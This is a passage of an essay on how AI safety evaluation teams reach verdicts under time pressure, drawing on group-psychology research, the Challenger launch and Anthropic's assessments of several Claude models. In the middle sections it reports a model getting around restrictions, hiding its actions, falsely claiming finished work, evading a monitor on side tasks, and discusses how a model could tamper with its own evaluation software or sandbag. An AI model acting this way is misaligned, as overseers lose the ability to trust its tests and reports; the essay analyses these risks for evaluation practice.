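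A group can also converge on the wrong answer even when each member reasons well. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) call this an informational cascade. Suppose 15 reviewers have each read different transcripts, and each reviewer's transcripts point to the right verdict two times out of three. They announce their verdicts in turn. If the first two say "pass", the third should also say "pass" even if her own transcripts suggest a fail, because two sets of transcripts outweigh one. The fourth learns nothing from her verdict, since she would have said "pass" whatever she had read, so he faces the same choice she did, and all 15 may end up saying "pass" based on the first two reviewers' evidence.

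In this example, the group ends up in a wrong cascade about 20 percent of the time. If the reviewers instead write down their verdicts before hearing anyone else's, the majority is wrong about 9 percent of the time. Adding reviewers would lower the 9 percent figure but not the 20 percent one. Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the theory with students who guessed which of two urns an experimenter was drawing from, and cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which they could have.

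Reviewers can avoid a cascade by giving their reasons, because a later reviewer can then describe the transcripts that worried her. The risk is greater when people share only their conclusions. An executive who hears that five teams are comfortable with a release may not know that four of them relied on the first team's judgment.

### When discussion makes a group more extreme

Groups often end a discussion with a more extreme version of the view most members held at the start. Psychologists call this group polarisation. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) had more than 500 mock juries set damages, and 27 percent of the juries awarded at least as much as the highest figure any member had favoured beforehand.

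People who already agree can reasonably become more confident after a discussion. Stasser and Titus describe three people who together know seven facts in favour of option A and four in favour of B. Each starts with three facts for A and two for B, some of which nobody else knows. If every fact doubles the odds for its side, each person should start at 2 to 1 in favour of A and end at 8 to 1 after hearing everything. But if all three had started with the same five facts, discussion would have given them no reason to move from 2 to 1.

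A safety team that becomes more confident during a meeting should be able to say what new evidence came up. Early test results are often reassuring, so group polarisation, which strengthens a team's initial leaning, will probably lead to a pass more often than a fail. After an alarming early result, it could also push a team towards a false fail.

### Rank and the approaching deadline

A group may give the same fact more weight when a senior person mentions it. Torrance (1954) gave problems to three-man bomber crews and found that a crew was more likely to accept the right answer when the pilot knew it than when the gunner did. Senior people can also improve a discussion. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) had teams of a resident doctor, an intern and a medical student diagnose cases. The teams discussed shared information more than unshared information, but the leaders repeated unshared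 information increasingly often as the discussion went on.

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, executives make the final decision, so evaluators present their evidence to people who can affect their careers. Neither company has published records that would show whether this makes evaluators more cautious about reporting bad news.

In field and laboratory experiments by Kruglanski and Webster (1991), group members rejected a dissenter more strongly when the dissent came close to the deadline or when a noisy room made thinking unpleasant. De Grada, Kruglanski and colleagues (1999) studied four-person groups negotiating how to divide a reward. Groups with a high need for closure put more pressure on members to conform, and their members participated less equally. Pierro, Mannetti and colleagues (2003) found that a few domineering members had more influence in such groups.

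This could be a particular problem in AI testing, where late evidence about capabilities is more likely to be bad news than early evidence. If an evaluator only gets an improved scaffold working two days before launch, the most important result arrives when colleagues are least willing to listen.

Kelly and Karau (1999) found, however, that time pressure could improve or harm a group's decision, depending on members' initial preferences. If a group already leans toward the right answer, time pressure leaves less opportunity for discussion to change members' minds.

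### The dispute over groupthink

Groupthink is the best-known explanation for bad group decisions. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the theory in 1972, after studying failures such as the US-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He argued that members of a close-knit group can want unanimity so much that they stop appraising alternatives realistically. Isolation, a forceful leader and stress make this more likely. The symptoms include self-censorship, pressure on dissenters and a false impression that everyone agrees.

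Critics accept that these symptoms occur but dispute Janis's explanation. Aldag and Fuller (1993) objected that most of the support came from case studies of known disasters, where researchers could look for the symptoms already knowing the outcome. Tetlock and colleagues (1992) rated historical accounts of government decisions and found that symptoms of groupthink were associated with poor procedures, but not with close-knit groups or stressful situations. Baron (2005) argued that the symptoms are common in ordinary groups and don't require Janis's special conditions.

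Familiarity sometimes helps. *Group composition and decision making* (Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale) compared groups of strangers with groups whose members knew each other. Strangers were most likely to identify the right suspect when everyone had the same clues, but groups with familiar members did better when individuals had clues of their own. A developer that split up a close team to prevent groupthink might therefore make it harder for members to combine information that only some of them have. The individual mechanisms behind groupthink have better support than the full theory, and they suggest more specific checks, such as asking who knows something that isn't in the report.

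### Challenger and the burden of proof

On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets, about whether to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was much colder than for any earlier launch, and Thiokol's engineers feared that the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would seal too slowly in the cold. They recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest launch so far. After that launch, they had found serious leakage past the seals.

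NASA managers challenged the recommendation and pointed out that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F (24°C). Thiokol asked for a break, during which a senior executive told the head of engineering to put on his management hat. Four managers then voted to recommend launching, without polling the engineers. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people on board died.

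Roger Boisjoly later told a presidential commission that he and the other engineers had been expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. Normally, a contractor had to show that its equipment was ready to fly.

When the evidence is inconclusive, the verdict depends on which side has the burden of proof. Under the usual rule, the launch would have waited because nobody could show that the seals would work near freezing. It went ahead because the rule was reversed to require proof that the seals would fail, which nobody could provide.

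The engineers could have made a stronger case with existing data. The discussion focused on flights with damaged seals, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The commission also counted the undamaged flights and found damage on only three of 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, but on all four at 63°F (17°C) or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) later estimated at least a 13 percent chance of a catastrophic seal failure at 31°F (−1°C).

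The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging, against the views of their engineers, to satisfy a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that engineers and managers had come to accept seal damage as normal over several years, one flight at a time and through official procedures, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. On her account, the NASA managers demanded the hard numbers that their engineering culture always demanded, and the engineers' charts didn't meet that standard. She does not think the managers knowingly risked lives.

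No single deadline could have led people to accept a known fault for years, so Vaughan's account better explains why the shuttle was still flying with one in January 1986. But Thiokol reversed its recommendation during a short break in which it gained no new data, which management pressure explains better. The two accounts are compatible, because people who have come to see damage as normal will find it easier to overrule a last-minute objection.

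The same reversal can happen in AI evaluation because many results neither rule out danger nor prove it. When a company requires evaluators to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, the burden of proof is on those who want to release it. If the final meeting instead considers whether anyone can prove that the model is over the threshold, the same evidence will lead to a pass. Reviewers can guard against this by checking on the last day that they are still applying the test set by the policy.

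### Sixteen colleagues and one threshold

Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey to judge that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Its system card reports that none of the 16 participants believed the model could be made to do so within three months, although the detailed account shows some disagreement.

Anthropic asked whether better scaffolding and tools would more likely than not make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, 11 people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Some of the five who answered "likely" or "already possible" had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each had either been thinking of an easier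 or different threshold, or was more pessimistic on reflection.

Anthropic had a good reason to check inconsistent answers, but it should also have checked some of the other 11. Because it followed up only the worrying answers, it could find errors in only one direction. If each of the other 11 had a 10 percent chance of changing to "likely" when questioned, the chance that at least one would have changed is 69 percent.

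METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey after Anthropic repeated the result in a later risk report. METR learned that one of the five respondents had never directly said that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different". In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) says that Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing response as a negative one, and that METR expected the company to correct the public report.

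METR objected more to the wording of Anthropic's staff survey than to the follow-up conversations. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant anything below 50 percent, so sixteen people who each saw a 40 percent chance that the model could replace a researcher would all have counted as "no". Staff also read in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key question appeared under a label about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this could encourage low estimates. It considered the follow-up conversations a minor issue and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, although it had seen only summaries of them.

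Even a perfectly worded survey of 16 colleagues would provide less evidence than 16 independent judgments, because the participants work for the same company, use similar tools and probably hear many of the same opinions about the model. Clemen and Winkler (1985) calculated that if any two experts' errors have a correlation of r, n experts provide as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 16 people are equivalent to four independent experts. With 0.5, they are equivalent to fewer than two, and adding more colleagues could not bring the total above two.

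Suppose, using invented percentages, that a respondent says "no" 90 percent of the time if the model is below the threshold and 60 percent of the time if it is above. Sixteen independent noes would favour "below" by about 657 to 1, but four would favour it by only 5 to 1. The original split of 11 noes to 5 yeses, taken at face value and treated as independent, would have favoured "above" by about 12 to 1. In this example, the result depends much more on whether the five misunderstood the question than on the one missing answer.

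Anthropic made the survey more informative by including people from general research channels and maintenance roles, whereas earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users. It acknowledges that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, and that people who seldom use a model know less about what it can do. Participants estimated that the model raised their productivity by anywhere from 30 to 700 percent, which suggests that they weren't all repeating a common opinion.

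People can also share a mistaken impression of how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19 percent. METR cites the trial as a reason to doubt that staff surveys are well calibrated. But the programmers overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their doubts about Opus 4.6 would be more convincing, though the trial used much older tools.

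The verdict was probably right. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research by Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, also accepted the release, but he objected to basing it on a staff survey and added that other developers' systems were worse.

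Anthropic may not have needed unanimity for a pass. It had set no limit in advance, but broadly expected a model over the threshold to get many positive answers across most or all of its research areas. The system card gives the 11–5 split and explains the inconsistencies, but only in its detailed account of the survey. Its summaries report only "none of 16", which made the verdict look firmer than the first answers did. They could have mentioned the split and still argued for a pass.

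### Dissent that reached the public

The five initial answers are unusual because they show disagreement inside a developer about a specific threshold. In its account of the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic says that its stress-testing team criticised the capability report, but it does not say what the criticism was. METR's objections are public because Anthropic, which had the right to veto the review, allowed METR to publish them and requested no redactions. The review appeared in May 2026, three months after the release, so it could affect later reports but not the original decision.

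At OpenAI, most of the known dissent has come through journalists and former employees. Members of the safety team complained about the one-week test of GPT-4o, while a colleague and a company spokesperson defended it. In September 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that staff had worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results. According to its sources, a later analysis found that the released model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's system card, published in August, had rated the model's persuasion risk "medium", the highest rating its policy then allowed for a release. If the later analysis also put the risk at medium, the early results had understated it, but the release did not break the policy.

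Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable future AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then said it was fine if meeting their safety standards delayed releases. Leike's team did long-term research, so his criticism concerns the company's priorities more than any particular verdict.

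It is hard to tell from such cases how common dissent is. Staff satisfied with a verdict have little reason to call a newspaper, and those who object may have reasons to stay silent. In the week Leike resigned, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and would change the terms. The company later released most former employees from the agreements.

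## What three Anthropic assessments report about short timelines

Most accounts of rushed testing at OpenAI come from anonymous staff, but Anthropic has itself described haste in its safety work on three models: Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. These disclosures make Anthropic easier to study, but they don't show that it performs worse than other developers, since a company could test faster and publish nothing about it. Anthropic also chose what to disclose, so it may have left out other problems, and it had no slower assessment of the same model to compare with a hurried one.

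### A 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let its staff work with a new model snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Staff could then run it in coding tools that let a model take actions on a computer, sometimes without a person approving each one. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic added a 24-hour review, which earlier models had not gone through. The company wanted assurance that the model wouldn't damage the company's internal systems. During the review, it kept the model out of the coding tools and gave only a small group access, while specialists in alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security examined it.

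The team ran about a dozen light checks in parallel. In one, an AI model simulated users and computer systems to test Mythos Preview's behaviour. The team repeated this check after suppressing Mythos Preview's internal signs of recognising a test. Other checks tested whether the model could evade safeguards, whether it deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities, and how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning. The team also replayed a week of real requests from staff to coding models, and reviewed Mythos Preview's recent behaviour in training. Security specialists tried to get Mythos Preview to steal cryptographic keys or Anthropic's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

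Mythos Preview refused to help with either kind of theft, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it could do more reasoning without writing it down. It also sometimes claimed to have done work it hadn't, which is more dangerous in a model that is harder to monitor.

The team found no evidence that the model was pursuing coherent goals of its own, and combined its findings into a single recommendation to proceed. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and Anthropic gave staff access to the model on 24 February. Anthropic doesn't mention whether anyone on the team objected. Leaders who see one recommendation instead of a dozen sets of results may not learn of an objection unless the team includes it.

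### What the review missed

Anthropic later found that the review had missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. When early versions hit an obstacle, they sometimes took reckless steps to finish the task, such as getting around restrictions. In rare cases they seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with versions before the final one. It says it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first let staff use these versions. It changed the model's training in response. Anthropic believes the risk was manageable but says the surprise sets a "concerning precedent".

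Whether the verdict was a false pass depends on what the review was meant to rule out. If it was meant to rule out the model having harmful goals of its own, Anthropic still thinks the verdict was right, because the model appeared to be trying to complete users' tasks, though by unacceptable means. If it was meant to rule out the model causing damage inside the company, the verdict was wrong, since some incidents disrupted colleagues' work or exposed internal material. Anthropic calls the review a "coarse go/no-go check on the most acute misalignment risks", which suggests the narrower aim of ruling out harmful goals. But Anthropic also says it arranged the review to guard against damage to its systems.

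Anthropic passed the model as quickly as North did in the earlier example, but the verdict wasn't very firm. Like South, Anthropic was willing to respond to new evidence, and it kept monitoring the model and changed it when problems appeared. However, the model was already working inside the company's real systems when it produced this evidence.

### Whether more time would have helped

Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed this behaviour, and a longer window alone would have addressed only some of them.

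The review included too little testing of the model in long sessions with computer tools, the setting that worried Anthropic most. The AI model that simulated users and systems has trouble staying convincing over a very long transcript. With a second day, the team could have run more simulations, but they would have had the same weakness. Tests inside real coding tools would be more realistic, and Anthropic can build such tests before a new model is ready. Long sessions would still need some extra time, because a twelve-hour session takes half of a 24-hour window no matter how many others run alongside it.

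The worst behaviour was also rare. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than one in 500,000. By the 3/n rule for rare events, a team would need at least 1.5 million responses to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such case of dishonesty. More time would help, as would more computing power or a better choice of situations to test.

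Anthropic found that the model most often got around restrictions when it lacked the access it needed or when its tools failed. Suppose a behaviour appears in one in 50,000 ordinary sessions, but in one in 5,000 sessions with a broken tool. A team that runs 10,000 ordinary sessions a day has an 18 percent chance of seeing the behaviour on the first day and a 63 percent chance within five days. If the team breaks the tool in all 10,000 sessions, the chance on the first day rises to 86 percent.

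It is hard to know in advance which situations to test. The model had shown loosely similar behaviour during training, which gave Anthropic some warning, but the company couldn't tell how this would carry over to real use. The warning looks clearer in hindsight than it would have in February.

Restricting access to a small group protected Anthropic's systems, but the group used the model in fewer ways than the whole staff would have. Giving the same group more days would have helped only a little. Anthropic could instead widen access in stages, although each stage would expose more of its systems. The replayed requests partly substituted for wider access, but staff had written them for earlier models, and once they had Mythos Preview, they often gave it more freedom and checked on it less.

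Finally, Anthropic says that the 24-hour window "encouraged focus on the most blatant failures". More time would probably have helped most with this problem. This explanation is also the closest to the psychological research on time pressure, but it doesn't show early closure. A team with one day may sensibly look first for the most harmful failures, and Anthropic doesn't report that this team ignored evidence it could have considered.

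Anthropic also plans to rehearse its tests on an earlier model snapshot, as OpenAI's team did for GPT-4o. This lets testers fix faults before the testing period starts, so they can spend more of that period on the new model.

The later assessment of Mythos Preview took many hundreds of hours of expert work, and staff read hundreds or thousands of transcripts. Late in the process, Anthropic discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities and to place too much trust in monitoring its written reasoning. If Anthropic had finished sooner, it might not have found these problems before release.

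### Opus 4.6 and its own tests

Anthropic reports that its staff used Opus 4.6 extensively, through the company's coding tool Claude Code, to debug the software that ran the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure".

This makes the evaluations less independent, so their results are less informative even if the model acts honestly. A model with harmful goals could change the testing software to stop it recording dangerous behaviour.

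The model could also distort a result by accident. For example, it might fix a bug in the evaluation software by counting every run that exceeds a time limit as a failure. If the model can complete the hardest tasks but only slowly, its score will be too low, and the team may wrongly conclude that it lacks a dangerous ability. An engineer with a deadline might see that the software is running again and accept the fix without checking it. Anthropic warns that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

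Anthropic didn't think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It believed its current training methods were unlikely to produce models with dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it found no evidence of such goals in this model. But some of the tests behind that finding may have run on software the model had helped repair, so the argument is partly circular.

The circularity matters more if tampering would be effective. Suppose the team thinks there is a 1 percent chance that Opus 4.6 has harmful goals. Suppose also that the tests would catch 80 percent of models with such goals and wrongly flag 5 percent of models without them. If Opus 4.6 passes, the estimate falls to 0.2 percent. But if a model with harmful goals could tamper with the software so that the tests caught it only 20 percent of the time, a pass would lower the estimate only to 0.8 percent. The team would then rely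 almost entirely on its confidence in the training methods.

The capability results give some independent support to Anthropic's conclusion. A model hiding its abilities would have scored lower, but Opus 4.6 scored too high for a straightforward rule-out. A fault in the testing software also wouldn't directly affect answers to Anthropic's staff survey. These points are less reassuring about tests of behaviour, because a model with harmful goals would have reason to score low for deception, which is also the result its developer hopes for. Outside tests of behaviour, such as the UK AI Security Institute's work on Opus 4.6, are therefore especially useful, provided the testers use their own software.

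Anthropic's reasons also don't cover interference by a model without harmful goals. Soon after the release of Opus 4.6, an early version of Mythos Preview disrupted other people's evaluations while carrying out a legitimate request. That disruption was obvious, but a small error in how a test counts failures might go unnoticed.

More time would help with this problem more directly than it would have helped the 24-hour review, because staff could read the model's changes or make the repairs themselves. But they might instead use it to run more tests with the same software. Anthropic says it is developing ways to reduce the risk and expects the problem to grow as models become more capable and schedules remain tight.

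### A model's review of the Opus 4.7 assessment

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 to the public on 16 April, nine days after it published the Mythos Preview system card. Before the release, it had Mythos Preview review a near-final draft of the alignment section of the Opus 4.7 system card, which covered the model's behaviour and possible goals. Mythos Preview could also read relevant internal Slack discussions. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), a blog post that quotes the exchange, reports that Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented the company's internal investigations or left out important concerns.

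Mythos Preview called the draft "a fair summary" that disclosed the three issues staff had discussed most. But it described some points in the opening summary as "milder" than the detailed findings or the language researchers had used during the work. It also wrote that staff had prepared the assessment "under real time pressure" and would have liked more time to resolve some open questions. Evidence from internal use was thinner than for some earlier releases. Mythos Preview advised readers to keep these limitations in mind. According to allthings.how, a technology site, Anthropic broadly agreed with the review.

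The main open question was how Opus 4.7's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, deception increased slightly more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic called the effect modest overall but the results "moderately concerning", because some of the model's apparent honesty might depend on the situation resembling a test. If it does, the other behavioural tests are weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

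The wording became more reassuring as the documents got shorter. In the detailed section, Anthropic called the results "moderately concerning". The system card's executive summary included the finding but described the effect as modest. In its launch announcement, Anthropic didn't mention the finding. It reported low rates of deception and called the model "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior". The verdict would seem firmer to someone who read only the announcement than to someone who read the full assessment.

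The launch date did not necessarily cause the milder wording. A summary has to leave out qualifications, and researchers may use stronger language early in an investigation than they do after examining the evidence. Mythos Preview found that the detailed sections matched the conclusions of the internal discussion.

The shortage of evidence from internal use is harder to dismiss. Anthropic found Mythos Preview's worst behaviour by monitoring staff use, after a day of planned tests had missed it. With less of this evidence for Opus 4.7, the company was less likely to find similar problems before the public did. But Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its mistakes would probably do less damage.

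*Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* questions why Anthropic released Opus 4.7 after withholding Mythos Preview, and suggests that doubts about test awareness had been enough to prevent Mythos Preview's release. But Anthropic says it withheld Mythos Preview largely because of the model's cybersecurity abilities, and that it still had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour. The two decisions are therefore not clear evidence that Anthropic lowered its standard.

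### What a model-written review can establish

In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic asked Mythos Preview whether the draft matched its internal investigations, not whether Opus 4.7 was safe. If the investigators had all missed the same problem, Mythos Preview could have called their summary fair without noticing it. Staff may also have had doubts they never posted on Slack. Mowshowitz adds that the wording of the request didn't seem to give the model full permission to say what it thought.

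Within these limits, a model can compare confidential discussions with the public account while the developer keeps the discussions private, which is difficult for an outside reviewer to do. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, argued that this makes the account easier to trust, because outsiders would only have to believe that the company hadn't lied about the model's answer, rather than trust the company's judgment on a question where it has an interest in the result.

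The review included criticism, but the comments about time pressure and open questions seem to come from the authors' own discussions. These comments are good evidence that staff wanted more time, though they can't show whether more time would have changed the verdict.

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggested testing the reviewer on summaries deliberately made unreasonable to varying degrees. If the reviewer calls 90 percent of accurate summaries fair, but only 30 percent of summaries that omit a serious concern, a favourable review triples the odds that a summary is accurate rather than missing such a concern. If it instead calls 80 percent of the faulty summaries fair, a favourable review provides almost no evidence of accuracy.

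The reviewer may also share blind spots with the model under assessment, since Anthropic trained both. *Section 4b*, by hugobowne, summarises an earlier test of whether Claude models favour text that they believe another Claude model wrote. Mythos Preview showed a bias of less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. This is reassuring, but a reviewer that shows no favouritism could still accept the same mistaken assumptions as its developer. Mowshowitz also doubts this kind of test, because the model may be able to tell who really wrote the text.

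Anthropic controlled the process too. It wrote the request, provided the internal discussions and decided what to publish. It deserves credit for publishing an answer that criticised its work. It could make later reviews more valuable by promising, before it sees the answer, to publish it. Mowshowitz proposes letting selected outsiders question the model at length while it has access to internal material, with monitoring to prevent leaks.

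### Later assessments

Anthropic said it would repeat the review for future models before using them internally, with rehearsals and more tests inside real coding tools. By the time it published the Mythos Preview system card, it had improved its simulated sessions somewhat and added tests for reckless behaviour. The best measure of these changes would be how much serious misbehaviour a later review catches, compared with how much emerges only after it.

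In later assessments, Anthropic also relied on comparisons with models it had already assessed. In its May system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model was no more capable than Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risks remained low with current safeguards. In July, it noted that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk. It also found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5.

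Such comparisons are a sensible use of limited time, since a less capable model will often be less dangerous. But if the earlier verdict was wrong, the later one may repeat the error. A less capable model can also behave worse, so the developer still has to test its behaviour directly.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong essay, argues that the evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions, as may also have happened among the 16 colleagues in the Opus 4.6 survey. The essay claims that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

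Evaluations can also create risks. In a later system card covering Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited "increased uncertainty" after disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. A longer testing window gives evaluators more chances to find dangerous behaviour, but it also increases the risk that the model will cause harm if the test environment isn't secure.

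## Procedures that delay a verdict or keep it open

Teams need different procedures for different failures, because a longer testing window doesn't stop colleagues from copying one another's verdicts, and a careful vote can't replace a test that nobody ran. AI developers already use some of the procedures below, but nearly all the experiments on them come from medicine, drug regulation and psychology laboratories.

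### Rules fixed before the first result

A team that chooses its limit after seeing the scores can usually find one that the model passes. It can also keep extending a test until the model passes, as in the earlier example. To prevent both, the team can write down before testing which score counts as a rule-out, how many runs it will do and who may extend the test.

Wald's test also needs a rule for running out of time, because the result may still be between the two cut-offs when the evaluation window closes. If the team has agreed to hold the model until the test finishes, the release waits. If the team has not agreed on a rule, it will decide in the last meeting, when its members are likely to want an answer most.

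Some evidence that advance rules matter comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 trials (8 percent) found one. Better ordinary care may explain part of the drop, since it leaves less room for a new drug to help, but the drop is so large that flexible analysis probably accounted for some of the earlier successes.

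AI developers' policies are much looser than a trial protocol. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so they could skip those steps without breaking their policies. The scores cover only the written policies, so a company may behave better than its policy requires, and at least one developer, Anthropic, has since rewritten its policy.

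A limit fixed early may turn out to be wrong. Anthropic, for example, had a plausible reason to lower its warning limit in the virus protocol trial. A team that changes its limit can report the verdict under both the old and new limits and explain the change, so that readers can see whether the change affects the verdict.

Without a rehearsal, testers can spend the evaluation window repairing their tools. OpenAI's dry runs for GPT-4o moved that work to the weeks before the model arrived, and Anthropic planned the same after its review of Mythos Preview. A rehearsal takes staff time and can't expose faults that only a more capable model triggers. Minimum windows, such as the EU Code's 20 business days, protect testers only if the count starts when their access works. Otherwise, a team that waits six business days for a working account has 14 left to test the model.

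### Private judgments and simultaneous votes

Reviewers can prevent an informational cascade by writing down their verdicts before anyone speaks. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts also start by giving their estimates privately. A coordinator then circulates the estimates and reasons without names, and the experts revise. Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties.

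To uncover a hidden profile, Ines, Tom and Farid would have had to write down both their private verdicts and what each of them had noticed, including details that seemed too small to matter. A probability is more useful than a yes or no because it shows how unsure each person is.

Written judgments take perhaps half an hour per reviewer, but they leave a record that a court could order the company to hand over. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. AI developers face the same risk. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". That risk gives a company a reason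 to discourage staff from putting doubts in writing, which would bring back the problem that written judgments solve.

The US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, panels of outside experts who make recommendations on drugs, used to vote one member at a time. The agency worried that members might copy earlier votes, so in 2007 it began switching to simultaneous votes, after which members explain their choices. Newham and Midjord (2019) used a statistical model to compare votes under the two systems. They estimated that about half the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes went the other way, and that about 9 percent of sequential votes did go against the voter's own assessment.

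On a panel of 11, that is one vote, which could reverse a 6–5 result but not a 9–2 one. The estimate depends on the statistical model, since nobody can observe a panelist's private view. Following an earlier voter can be sensible if that person knows more, but the committee can discuss who knows more before it votes. It therefore loses little by voting simultaneously, which takes almost no effort.

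Panelists also have no stake in the launch. Members of a developer's safety team may vote alike, even without seeing each other's votes, if they all know that the chief executive wants a release on Thursday.

### Pre-mortems

The psychologist Gary Klein designed the pre-mortem to counter overconfidence. Before a team commits to a plan, its leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has failed badly and to spend a few minutes writing down why. Nobody seems disloyal for raising a problem, because everyone has the same task.

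Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 people assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a pre-mortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who listed its pros and cons or criticised it in the ordinary way. So pre-mortems seem to make verdicts less firm, but it is unknown whether they make verdicts more accurate. Klein has cited a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington for the claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying its causes, but that study didn't check whether the explanations people gave were correct.

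An AI safety team might imagine that a model has deleted a customer's database three months after release. To explain the failure, one member writes that the tests never included a broken tool, and another writes that one product had no monitoring. If the team holds the exercise early enough, it can run the missing test and check the product. On the last afternoon, it could only ignore these explanations or fail the model because of something a colleague imagined.

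### Devil's advocates, dissenters and critical teams

Some teams assign a member to argue against the majority. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested whether this works as well as real disagreement by comparing groups that heard a sincere dissenter with groups that heard an assigned devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led people to produce more and better solutions, even when compared with an advocate who the group knew really held the assigned position. Being assigned the role therefore seems to have weakened the arguments. In another experiment, Nemeth, Connell and colleagues (2001) found that a devil's advocate prompted people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

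Listeners may have a good reason to discount an assigned critic. If a sincere reviewer objects to 60 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, an objection from that reviewer multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by six. An assigned critic objects to every model, so the objection itself is not evidence that the model is unsafe, and listeners can weigh only the critic's arguments.

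Nemeth's experiments measured how people thought, but a safety team cares more about whether people decide correctly. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave 135 three-person groups a hiring decision with a hidden profile. Groups that initially agreed on a wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that initially disagreed did better, even when no member preferred the best candidate at the start, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively.

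An assigned critic may still be better than none. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that groups using devil's advocates made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, though the consensus groups were more satisfied. A team can often do better by finding a member who already disagrees. If reviewers write down probabilities before they meet, the chair can invite whoever gave the highest estimate to speak first.

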